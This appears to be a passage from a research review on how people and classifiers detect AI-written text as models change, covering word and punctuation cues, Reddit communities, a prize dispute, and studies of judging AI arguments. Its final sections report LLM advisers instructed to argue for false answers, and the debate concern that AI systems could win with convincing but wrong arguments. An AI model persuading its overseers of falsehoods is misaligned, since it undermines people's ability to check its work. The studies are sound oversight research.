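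Experienced users may also struggle with models that do not write in the usual chatbot style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with professionally trained writers and found that readers preferred the output of AI trained on authors' books. Preferring a text is different from judging whether AI wrote it, but a model trained to imitate one novelist is likely to lose some of the stock phrases that heavy users of ChatGPT have learned to recognise.

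The five human experts judged articles from only three models, all released in 2024, and tests of comparably experienced readers on the models of 2026 are hard to find. Meanwhile, AI models have become much better at detecting AI prose. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the experts' guidebook, it caught only one of the 30 disguised articles. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) cites a September 2026 evaluation in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra detected AI prose about as well as commercial detection programs. The paper also measures improvement across 72 models released over two years in judging who wrote a text and who had its ideas.

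## Accuracy measured from one model version to the next

No published experiment seems to have trained people on one language model and then tested them on its successor. The readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* practised and were tested on GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues tested people on a second face generator, but it was older than the one used in training. The experts who encountered o1-Pro's output halfway through their study had never taken a course. The effect of a new release on learned cues therefore has to be inferred from untrained readers who judged successive models and from computer programs trained on one version and tested on the next.

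### Untrained readers on GPT-4 and GPT-5

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed each of 3,824 people a short story about deception, irony or misunderstanding and two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. All the answers were correct, so readers couldn't use mistakes to tell which one came from the AI. Each reader judged only one pair and therefore had no chance to learn during the experiment.

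With GPT-4, d′ was 1.36 among readers asked to pick the AI answer and 1.10 among those asked to pick the human one. With GPT-5, the figures were 0.77 and 0.27. Readers therefore chose correctly in about three-quarters of the GPT-4 pairs and three-fifths of the GPT-5 pairs.

The texts had become somewhat harder to tell apart. The researchers fitted a simple statistical classifier to each model's answers, using 12 features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. Readers' accuracy fell far more because they still took length as a sign of AI, although GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, were not longer than people's. They made little use of typing errors and dense punctuation, which would have helped.

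Frequent chatbot users seem to have adjusted. When asked to pick GPT-5's answer from a pair, they did better than other readers, no longer relied on length, and gave weight to punctuation and typing errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that exposure helps people update the cues they use. But frequent users had no advantage when asked to pick the human answer, which is odd because identifying one answer also identifies the other.

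### Twenty-three versions of three model families

Researchers can retrain and retest programs as often as they like. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions rewrite each abstract by reducing it to bullet points and then expanding the points into a paragraph. The versions dated from June 2023 to August 2026, and fourteen came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta.

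The researchers then trained classifiers on about 3,200 of the original abstracts and an equal number of rewrites, and tested them on papers not used in training. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts, and varied which model versions supplied the rewrites.

| Rewrites used in training | Rewrites judged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The version being judged | All 23 versions | 99.9% (median) |
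| That version and the company's earlier ones | All 23 versions | 99.3% (median) |
| The company's earlier versions only | 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors | 95.4% (median) |
| The company's earlier versions only | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| The company's earlier versions only | Muse-Glimmer (Meta) | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version | 0.6% at most |
| Qwen2.5 only | Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | 86% |

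Most releases reduced detection little, if at all. Among the 18 successors for which detection stayed high, the lowest rate was 85.5%, for GPT-5.1. The smaller updates of earlier years seem to have had similarly little effect, since *M4* (2023) found that a classifier trained on ChatGPT's output from March 2023 still worked on its output from that September. The larger drops came with two releases, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, each of which began a new generation of its company's models.

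The strict threshold makes these two failures look more complete than they were. If the classifier's scores followed the bell curves of signal detection theory, the 26.6% detection rate on GPT-5 with 1% false alarms would mean a d′ of about 1.7, which would give 80% accuracy with an unbiased threshold. The same conversion gives about 61% on Muse-Glimmer. The classifiers still did better than chance, though by far less than before, and the collapse also appeared when Nakajima and Mizuno allowed 5% false alarms.

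Differences in vocabulary largely explain which releases lowered the classifiers' accuracy. The researchers scored the difference in word frequencies between each pair of versions, from 0 (identical usage) to 1 (no words in common). The larger the difference between two versions, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their nearest predecessors. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the time between releases.

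A model's generation mattered more than the company that made it. A classifier trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time. A classifier trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, though OpenAI made both models. Training on newer models did not help classifiers catch older models' rewrites either. Classifiers trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

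Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, also found a change with GPT-5, in a different kind of writing. The study trained classifiers on essays that OpenAI models had written for two prompts from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools. Classifiers trained on essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini generally recognised essays from the other three models well, but performed poorly on essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini, which resembled each other.

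### How a classifier differs from a person

These programs learned from thousands of labelled pairs, while the people in training experiments saw between three and a few dozen examples. The programs could pick up small differences in word frequency that no reader would notice. A new model release that slightly shifts hundreds of word frequencies could therefore ruin a program's accuracy without affecting a person who looks for invented quotations.

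The programs also lacked some cues that people use. Nakajima and Mizuno converted dashes and curly quotation marks to plain characters in every text, because the old abstracts had lost such typography when they were added to a database. The models were also rewriting real research, so the content came from people and left out the vagueness and lack of purpose that the most consistent of the expert annotators looked for.

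A trained classifier applies the same rule until someone retrains it, but people can reconsider. A reader who sees a new model's output every day may notice that its writing patterns have changed, as the frequent chatbot users apparently did. Reconsidering can also make a reader less accurate. Hao's classifiers had little difficulty moving from GPT-4o to o1, but one of the five experts in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* adopted a misleading cue when o1-Pro arrived and missed most of its articles.

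The classifier results are therefore better evidence of when cues stop working than of how much accuracy people lose. A simpler program that only counted words also collapsed at the same version changes, so the failures reflected real changes in the AI's writing rather than a quirk of one kind of neural network. Readers who rely on typical AI words can reasonably be expected to have trouble at the same releases, though there is less reason to expect their detection rate to fall to 4%.

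### How losses would add up

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a trained reviewer is right a share A of the time on a test where guessing gives 50%, and that a share r of her above-chance accuracy survives each release. After k releases her accuracy is

50% + (A − 50%) × r^k

The table starts from an accuracy of 80%.

| Share surviving each release | After 1 release | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
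|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 77% | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| r = 0.7 | 71% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| r = 0.4 | 62% | 55% | 52% | 50% |

Five releases can now happen within a year. According to *Frontier models need only one text*, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and had reached GPT-6.2 by mid-November, with four numbered versions in between. At r = 0.7, a reviewer who took a course on GPT-5.4 would have been right 55% of the time on GPT-6.2.

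Nobody has measured r for trained people. The closest figure comes from untrained readers in Zhao and colleagues' study, whose above-chance accuracy was a little under half as high on GPT-5 as on GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 between those two models. If the loss was spread evenly over those three releases and GPT-5, r would be about 0.8. This is only a rough estimate, because different people judged the two models and different writers supplied the human answers.

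The formula's weakest assumption is that r stays the same. In the PNAS experiment, most releases reduced above-chance accuracy only a little, and two removed nearly all of it. A reviewer whose skill behaved that way might keep 95% of her above-chance accuracy at each of two releases and a quarter of it at the third. Her overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 77% over the first two releases, then to 57% at the third. An employer who tested her after the first two would conclude that the course had lasting effects. With this pattern, retraining on a fixed timetable would often come when nothing had changed and sometimes months too late. A quick test on each new model, or a comparison of its vocabulary with that of older models, would better show when reviewers need a new course.

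### What retraining restores

Retraining classifiers restores nearly all of their lost accuracy. When the training set included the new version's rewrites as well as those of earlier versions, median detection was 99.3%. Hao likewise found that a classifier trained on essays from all the models recognised each model's essays very well.

Commercial detection programs depend on such updates. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram, one of the best known, after the release of GPT-5.4. It labelled only 34% of the new model's texts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was almost perfect on older models. Later in 2026, Nakajima and Mizuno found that the same version of Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. GPT-5 had been out for a year by then and Muse-Glimmer for only weeks, so Pangram's makers had probably had time to train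 it on GPT-5 but not on Muse-Glimmer.

Reviewers cannot replace old cues with new ones, because texts by older models stay in circulation. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. When they flagged every abstract that at least one of 23 separate classifiers had flagged, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all the versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included some of them. People could face a similar choice. A reviewer who adds a list of suspicious signs for each new model, and never drops one, will find more and more human writing that matches something on a list.

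Retraining also requires up-to-date human writing. Anyone can generate examples from a new model in minutes, but human examples are harder to get because a text written in 2026 may include AI writing. Older texts are a poor substitute because human style changes too. Ren and colleagues trained an existing word-based method on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, when almost nobody was using language models to write them. The method estimated that machines had written 15.1% of the sentences.

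No amount of retraining helps if the cues are gone. Ren and colleagues express the limit with the total variation distance between human and AI text, which is 0 when the two are statistically identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all:

highest possible accuracy = (1 + distance) / 2

Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the share of human texts and the share of AI texts that a reviewer identifies correctly. At a distance of 0.4, no reviewer can do better than 70%, however well trained. In the earlier formula, retraining resets k to zero, but A may be lower than it was for the previous model.

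Language models do not seem close to that limit yet. Ren and colleagues separated human from AI text almost perfectly with suitably trained classifiers, even from single sentences, although they describe the task as hard for people. So in practice, reviewers are limited by how much of the difference they can perceive. If a release removes the few cues readers can see but leaves many small statistical ones, a classifier will regain its accuracy after retraining, but a person may not.

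Reviewers who read many texts at once can also look for similarities among them. Ren and colleagues developed classifiers that adjust to a new model using a batch of unlabelled texts, which works because a model's outputs tend to resemble one another. They mention two professors who asked students to admit to unauthorised AI use and noticed that unusually many replies contained the words "sincerely apologize". A teacher marking a class's essays could watch for the same kind of repetition without knowing which model her students use.

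### Whether detection keeps getting harder

As models have improved, people's accuracy at detecting AI text has gone down, then up, then down again. Crowd workers in Clark and colleagues' 2021 experiment did no better than guessing on GPT-3 text. Later models were more capable, yet the expert annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) were right 87.6% of the time on about 9,000 examples in several languages, and Zhao and colleagues' ordinary readers did well against GPT-4. Accuracy then fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as one would expect if better models are harder to detect. The texts and readers varied too much for these numbers to form a proper trend, but they don't support a steady decline.

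One likely reason for the rise is chat training. The GPT-3 of 2021 was a base model, trained only to continue text, so it wrote in whatever style it was given. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people rate highly. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that this extra training changes a model's linguistic profile. The chatbot ends up with its own style, which readers can learn to recognise.

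An experiment with a small model supports this explanation. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) reports that training Llama-7B with RLHF improved its answers but made them longer, more repetitive, less varied and easier for two detection programs to identify. Some of this effect may come from length alone, since such programs identify longer texts more easily. The experiment did not test human readers, but the freelancers' profiles that fooled people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments are also consistent with the explanation, because the researchers had trained GPT-3 to imitate real profiles rather than to write like a chatbot.

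Comparisons between models released at about the same time also show that a model's capability is a poor guide to how hard its text is to detect. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth and colleagues found that readers rated GPT-4's news texts as much more human than those of the later GPT-4o (0.20 against 0.47, where 0 means definitely human). Their larger study, *Can Humans Tell?*, found no significant difference between GPT-4o and models small enough to run on a good home computer. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which the detector Binoculars did barely better than chance on Claude's text but well on text by several other models. Across the 23 model versions in the PNAS experiment, the detector Pangram's misses were not significantly related to release date.

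If much of what makes chatbots recognisable is a style that developers trained into them, developers can remove or replace that style in any release. This can happen without anyone intending it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5's answers had lost the extra length that made GPT-4 recognisable, although nobody had asked GPT-5 to imitate people. Reviewers should therefore expect their accuracy to rise or fall suddenly, and being able to recognise this year's model doesn't guarantee that they will recognise next year's.

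### AI models as judges of authorship

While people's results have gone up and down, AI models have become better at recognising AI text with almost every generation. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) asked 72 models whether the prose and the ideas in a set of documents each came from a person or an AI. GPT-4o (2024) got both answers right 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5.2 (2025) reached 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 91%. On prose alone, the three scored 55%, 75% and 94%. Accuracy rose closely with general ability (a correlation of 0.94 across 61 models).

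The best models now match specialised detection programs. In a larger test for the same paper, Gemini 4 Carbon and a newer version of Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. None of the training courses described in earlier sections brought people close to this combination of a high detection rate and few false positives.

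In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge one another's texts to separate progress in detection from progress in writing. Average accuracy was 52.0% for the oldest generation of judges, 60.5% for models from 2024 and 2025, and 93.7% for models from 2026. The oldest judges labelled nearly every text human, and the middle group wrongly flagged 36.5% of human texts. Texts by the 2026 models were harder to recognise, and even judges from 2026 missed 13.4% of them, compared with 6–7% of texts by older models. Even so, detection had improved much more than writing. Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was a worse judge than their human readers, while GPT-5 was far better, with a d′ of about 2 on the same texts that had made people's scores fall.

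Models also do better with releases they have never seen. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including texts by two models released after it, but it did not name the exact version of any 2026 model. Some of a company's style evidently carries over from one version to the next, even when vocabulary changes enough that a classifier fails.

Such models could give reviewers feedback on texts from a new release, but their explanations would need checking first. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-5's explanations with the features that predicted its choices. The explanations listed an analytical tone, readability and detail as signs of AI, but GPT-5 tended to label texts with more of those qualities as human. Because its labels were usually right, a reviewer who trusted the explanations would learn to treat three signs of human writing as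 signs of AI.

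## How public lists of telltale signs go out of date

Most people who try to spot AI output have never taken a course in it. They pick up signs from articles, colleagues and social media, such as chatbots overusing "delve" and the em dash or image generators drawing six fingers. Published writing and online discussions show roughly when some of these signs were useful and what weakened them.

### "Delve" and similar words

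In the first half of 2024, "delves" appeared in biomedical abstracts 28 times as often as its earlier trend predicted. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues calculated this in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024) by extending each word's trend from 2021 and 2022, using 14.4 million PubMed abstracts. For comparison, "ebola" reached 9.9 times its expected frequency in 2015 and "zika" 40.4 times in 2017. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

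If AI caused the whole excess, it accounted for 27 of every 28 uses of "delves", or about 96%. The word was therefore strong evidence when it appeared, but it seldom did. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts containing various words in journals from MDPI, a large open-access publisher:

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
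| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| pivotal | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| enhancing | 1.4% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| thus | 4.6% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 19% of abstracts in MDPI journals in 2024 were AI-assisted. A reader who looked only for "delve" would have missed about 98% of them, even in the year when its use peaked, though they would have caught a few more by also looking for other forms of the verb.

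Writers seem to have started the decline of "delve". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked 1.3 million abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. They found that "delve" and "intricate" began to appear less often in April 2024, just after researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses. Other researchers had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not release that model until May, and Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have taken longer to affect published abstracts. They also note that words from their own, less widely cited list, such as "significant", kept becoming more common, though those words may be too ordinary to arouse suspicion anyway.

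Newer models probably completed the decline of words such as "delve" and "intricate". Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite old abstracts, and found that the newer ones had dropped both words. The use of other words has also changed with the models. "Together" became rarer in real abstracts and then much more common, which fits older models tending to avoid the word and newer ones tending to use it. "Via" has become more common in paper titles since 2025.

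A word can remain common after it is publicized as a sign of AI writing. Kobak and colleagues named "underscores" alongside "delves" in June 2024, yet "underscore" was more common in MDPI abstracts in 2025 than in 2024. By 2025, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, the probability that a given use came from AI was 97% for "underscores" but only 64% for "delve". A reviewer still following the best-known advice, to look for "delve", would have been relying on the weaker sign.

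Lists of telltale words can also go out of date at different rates. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found that the use of typical AI words peaked around 2024 and then declined. In engineering journals, Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, found that 31 such words appeared a combined 55.4 times per 10,000 words of abstract text in 2025, about twice the 27.0 predicted from earlier trends. Cokyasar's list includes everyday academic words such as "robust" and "significant", which may explain part of the difference.

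Those everyday words help estimate how many authors use AI, but they are poor evidence about a single abstract. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), the researcher chose words that publicity did not seem to have affected, including "additionally" and "valuable", but many people already used these words before ChatGPT existed. The researcher also notes that authors can easily delete words that AI overuses, but find it harder to add the ones it leaves out. Missing words might therefore stay informative for longer, but a person reading one abstract is unlikely to notice that "thus" appears too rarely.

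People can also weaken a cue by adopting it. Kosch and colleagues cite research that found words typical of ChatGPT becoming more common in unscripted podcast speech. As people pick up these words, a reviewer who relies on them will wrongly flag more human writing.

### The em dash

The em dash was never as strong a sign of AI writing as "delves", because many people used it long before chatbots did. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (October 2025) quoted a guide in which Wikipedia editors list em dashes among the signs but reassure readers that "no one is taking your em-dashes away".

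There is less evidence about how use of the em dash has changed over time, partly because the large studies of vocabulary leave out punctuation. The database that Cokyasar used contained none, and Geng and colleagues removed it before counting words. Their results therefore can't show whether chatbots now use fewer dashes, or whether people have stopped using them to avoid suspicion. Either way, a writer can remove every dash from a chatbot's draft in seconds.

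In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, dense punctuation still helped to identify GPT-5's answers. But those answers were unedited, and a slightly higher frequency of punctuation across many texts proves little about one essay.

Readers who cite the em dash often also cite much vaguer impressions. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) studied the reasons people gave for calling texts AI-generated, and found that they ranged from punctuation to a text being "soulless" or "AI-y". Some explanations cited errors as a sign of AI, and others cited a lack of errors. If a reader accepts both signs, no change in the models could prove that reader wrong, because almost any text will fit one of them.

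### Malformed hands

The advice to look for bad hands seems to have gone out of date mainly because image generators improved. The analysts whom Kamali and colleagues trained mentioned anatomy less after the talk when they looked at images from 2024. It is unclear whether developers worked on hands in particular or hands improved along with everything else. People who post images can also discard those with bad hands.

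People still look at hands, though. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, used language models to classify 10,745 comments from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people judge whether images, videos and recordings are real. Between May 2025 and April 2026, at most 12.8% of the comments that gave a reason mentioned faces, hands, fingers or limbs. About two-thirds of the comments that mentioned them judged the item AI-made, compared with 53% of all comments. These counts are rough because the models often disagreed with human annotators about which comments concerned anatomy.

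An extra finger is still good evidence that an image is AI-made, but readers can no longer assume that a photograph with normal hands is probably real. A list with only the advice "check the hands" leaves out this warning.

### Two Reddit communities

Forums like r/RealOrAI also show how people replace old cues. Jaron Mink of Arizona State University and colleagues analysed more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from that forum and a similar one, r/isthisAI. Mink describes several strategies people used there in an interview with De Vos in *The rise of AI suspicion*.

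Some people looked for physical errors, such as wrong lighting or objects that change shape. Others asked whether the scene was plausible, as with a picture of someone making 10,000 cupcakes in one room. People also compared items with their idea of what AI output looks like, and considered who might have a motive to fake them, such as a seller with an improbable product. Finally, they considered whether they trusted the item's source, whether others confirmed it, and whether it was older than the technology needed to fake it. Mink was surprised by how often people cited social media trends. Someone might doubt a doorbell-camera prank because they had seen many AI-made copies of that format on TikTok.

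According to Mink, people first looked for defects in images and for unconvincing video and audio. As generators improved, people relied less on a single obvious clue and more on the source, the timing and whether the item fitted a trend. This shift should help them keep up, because a better generator does not change where a photograph first appeared. The middle-school pupils who asked a suspected bot about the colour of the wall had found a similar test.

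Mink gives no figures for the shift in the interview, but the comments Elmas classified suggest it was limited. About 70% of them named something visible or audible in the item, 21% argued from how plausible it was or who would make it, and only 4% reported checking its origin. The 4% figure may be too low, because some posts were guessing games whose rules forbade giving away the answer.

Such records show which cues people mention and when, but not whether those cues led them to their verdict. Somebody may decide that an image feels wrong and then look for a reason, especially on r/RealOrAI, where anyone who calls an item AI-made has to explain why. The records also seldom show whether people were right, because most people who post on r/RealOrAI are asking for help with items they can't identify.

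The guessing games are a partial exception, because the person who posts the item knows the answer and can send it to the forum's bot. Elmas found 285 posts with both a confirmed answer and enough comments to calculate a community verdict. The community judged 72% of them correctly. It caught 80% of the AI-made items but also called 33% of the real ones AI-made, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. These rates could differ for ordinary images, because people posted these items as a challenge and only about 37% of posters confirmed the answer.

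The community became more suspicious over the year. Its odds of calling a real item AI-made rose by about 16% a month. Its odds of catching an AI-made item rose almost as fast, although that increase could be due to chance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. A year of shared practice, with the answers to many of the games published, seems to have made the community more willing to call items AI-made without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. The items may also have become harder, in which case members could have learned enough to keep their accuracy from falling.

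Accusations that written comments are AI-generated may be even less accurate. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) studied 25 million comments from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News and found that accusations of "AI slop" do not distinguish AI text from human text.

### Wikipedia's list of signs

Volunteers from WikiProject AI Cleanup maintain Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide to finding undisclosed chatbot text in the encyclopedia, with real examples from articles, drafts and comments. The version that FlowingData quoted describes the guide as a catalogue of patterns that recur across many thousands of instances, so it draws on far more text than one teacher or editor is likely to see.

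The guide says that some signs may not apply outside Wikipedia. A teacher who applies the list to student essays ignores this warning. The guide also says that not every text with these features is AI-generated, because language models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia itself. It adds that many elements of AI writing appear in editorials, blogs and fan fiction. A judge who applies the list to short stories may therefore mistake human writing for AI output.

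Volunteers can revise the guide at any time, so it can keep up better than a printed checklist or a recorded course. But texts by older models stay in circulation, so the best entry for a word like "delve" would also list the models or years it applies to. Wikipedia's editors could use those dates because the site records when somebody added each passage. A teacher can assume that an essay is recent, but someone checking an undated document would not know which period's signs to use.

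Writers can also use a public list to avoid detection. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" while revising abstracts, the words became rarer but did not disappear. The experiment with expert annotators used a similar instruction, based on the experts' own guidebook, to produce its disguised articles. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) found that style words in computer science abstracts have been much more likely to rise and then fall in frequency since language models arrived than in earlier periods, and suggests that writers avoiding detection may be one cause.

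### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Uncertain cues can damage a writer's reputation. In 2026, readers and then five judges narrowed the Commonwealth Short Story Prize's 7,806 entries to five regional winners (The Free Press, 2026). The magazine *Granta* published the winning stories. On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, posted that the Caribbean winner looked like "a 100% AI generated story" (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026). Accusations against two other winners followed.

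The Caribbean winner, Nazir, denied using AI. ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story* reports that he said he had dictated the story into his phone and refined each sentence over six or seven drafts. That process could explain the story's polish without AI, and Mink cites a polished style as an example of something people wrongly treat as a telltale sign.

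Nobody has established whether people or AI wrote the disputed stories. A detection program supported the accusations, but the publisher's own check was inconclusive. If people wrote the stories, readers damaged three authors' reputations by relying on bad cues. If AI wrote them, experienced literary judges missed it. The dispute therefore cannot show whether the accusers' cues were out of date, but it does show the harm in acting on cues that nobody can check.

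Screening every entry by eye would have made false accusations much more common. One reader with the expert annotators' individual false alarm rate of 5.6% would have flagged about 440 of the 7,806 entries even if people had written them all.

In June, the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that it was reviewing the winning stories and its own procedures. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, later said the review had looked at how the writers worked instead of relying on automated verdicts. *Granta* decided to end publishing partnerships in which it had no editorial control, but kept the stories on its website. Notes and early drafts are better evidence than a story's style because they do not depend on what the latest model's prose looks like. They are not proof, though, because a chatbot can write them too.

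## Experiments that teach people when an AI is wrong

A reader who knows that a chatbot wrote an answer still has to decide whether the answer is correct. Researchers have done much less to teach this skill, fault-finding, than to teach origin judgement. Their experiments have mostly taught the slightly different skill of knowing which AI system to trust or which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

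### Training people to judge AI arguments

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether people could become good judges of AI arguments. They were interested in debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which made the better case. Debate works only if honest arguments tend to win, which depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected that judges above some threshold of ability would reach correct answers they could not have reached alone. If judges fell below it, the AI systems would learn to exploit their biases and win with convincing but wrong arguments. Other ways of training models on people's approval carry the same risk.

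Some of Irving and Askell's optimism came from forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' predictions one or two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could similarly find or train "superjudges". But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, while an AI argument may concern a question that nobody can settle. Judges then get no correction, and researchers cannot measure whether training helped. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges do not.

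Irving and Askell also asked whether skill at judging arguments in one subject carries over to another. Reviewers need their skill to carry over to new subjects as well as new models, because people use better models for new kinds of work. Expertise often fails to carry over, but Irving and Askell thought the ability to evaluate an argument might.

A judge can also fail simply by misunderstanding the question. In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood it and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so did not correct it. In a later debate, Irving and Askell fixed this by letting the judge ask questions throughout.

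### Five conversations with an adviser

Seven years later, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether feedback improves people's judgement of AI arguments. Its four experiments used 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real ball. Participants answered every question and rated their confidence. In the first three experiments, they were right about half the time.

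Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5) that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time with some participants, half the time with others and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants gave the AI adviser's answer after that last conversation.

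| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's original answer | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Confident and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | Confident and correct | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | Confident, correct half the time | 90% | 55% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned after each conversation which answer was correct, and they then trusted the reliable adviser more. In the second, 128 students got no feedback, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Because these experiments ran at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and it confirmed the pattern. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily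 be due to chance.

In the first experiment, students who were unsure of their own answer adopted the always-wrong adviser's answer 61% of the time, even with feedback. This was clearly more often than they would have switched without any persuasion, which the researchers estimated at about 40% of the time for people with so little confidence.

The third experiment is the most useful for judging oversight because agreeing with the adviser in the last conversation always meant giving up a correct answer. Feedback lowered the rate of wrong approval from 48% to 21% among students whose adviser had always been wrong, but raised it from 38% to 67% among students whose adviser had always been right. With about 50 students in each group, each change is roughly three standard errors, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

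The average rate of wrong approval across the two kinds of adviser was therefore about the same with feedback (44%) as without it (43%). Feedback only changed which students made the mistake. Their trust was reasonable, since an adviser that has been right four times is probably right the fifth time. But a reviewer's job is to catch the exceptions, and a good record makes people less likely to catch them.

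Better models make this problem worse. When a model is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who gets feedback sees five errors in about 25 answers. When it is right 98% of the time, she needs feedback on about 250 answers to see five errors, and the other 245 correct answers give her reason to trust it.

### Trusting the adviser and seeing the flaw

The results strongly suggest that feedback worked by teaching students how often the adviser was right, rather than what a bad argument looks like.

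Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from an "AI assistant" that named an answer and gave no reasons. With feedback, 25% followed the hint in the last round if the earlier hints had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The hints contained no argument in which to find a flaw, yet feedback affected people's trust in much the same way as it did in the conversations. Jones and colleagues consider this consistent with people simply learning how reliable the adviser is.

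The first experiment allows a more direct check, because the adviser argued for a correct answer in about half of the last conversations. After feedback on four earlier conversations, students accepted 82% of its wrong answers and 76% of its right ones. For detecting wrong answers, this gives a d′ of about −0.2, which is too close to zero to distinguish from guessing. Students' accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Feedback was more useful to the Czech readers judging who wrote a text, though they had 17 pairs to learn from.

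People did see through some false arguments, mostly when they already knew the answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not have affected the result, and estimated that true and false claims were about equally persuasive to people who were 50% confident in their original answer. At 90% confidence, true claims were more persuasive by about 17 percentage points. This protection was limited because participants felt at least 90% confident about only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

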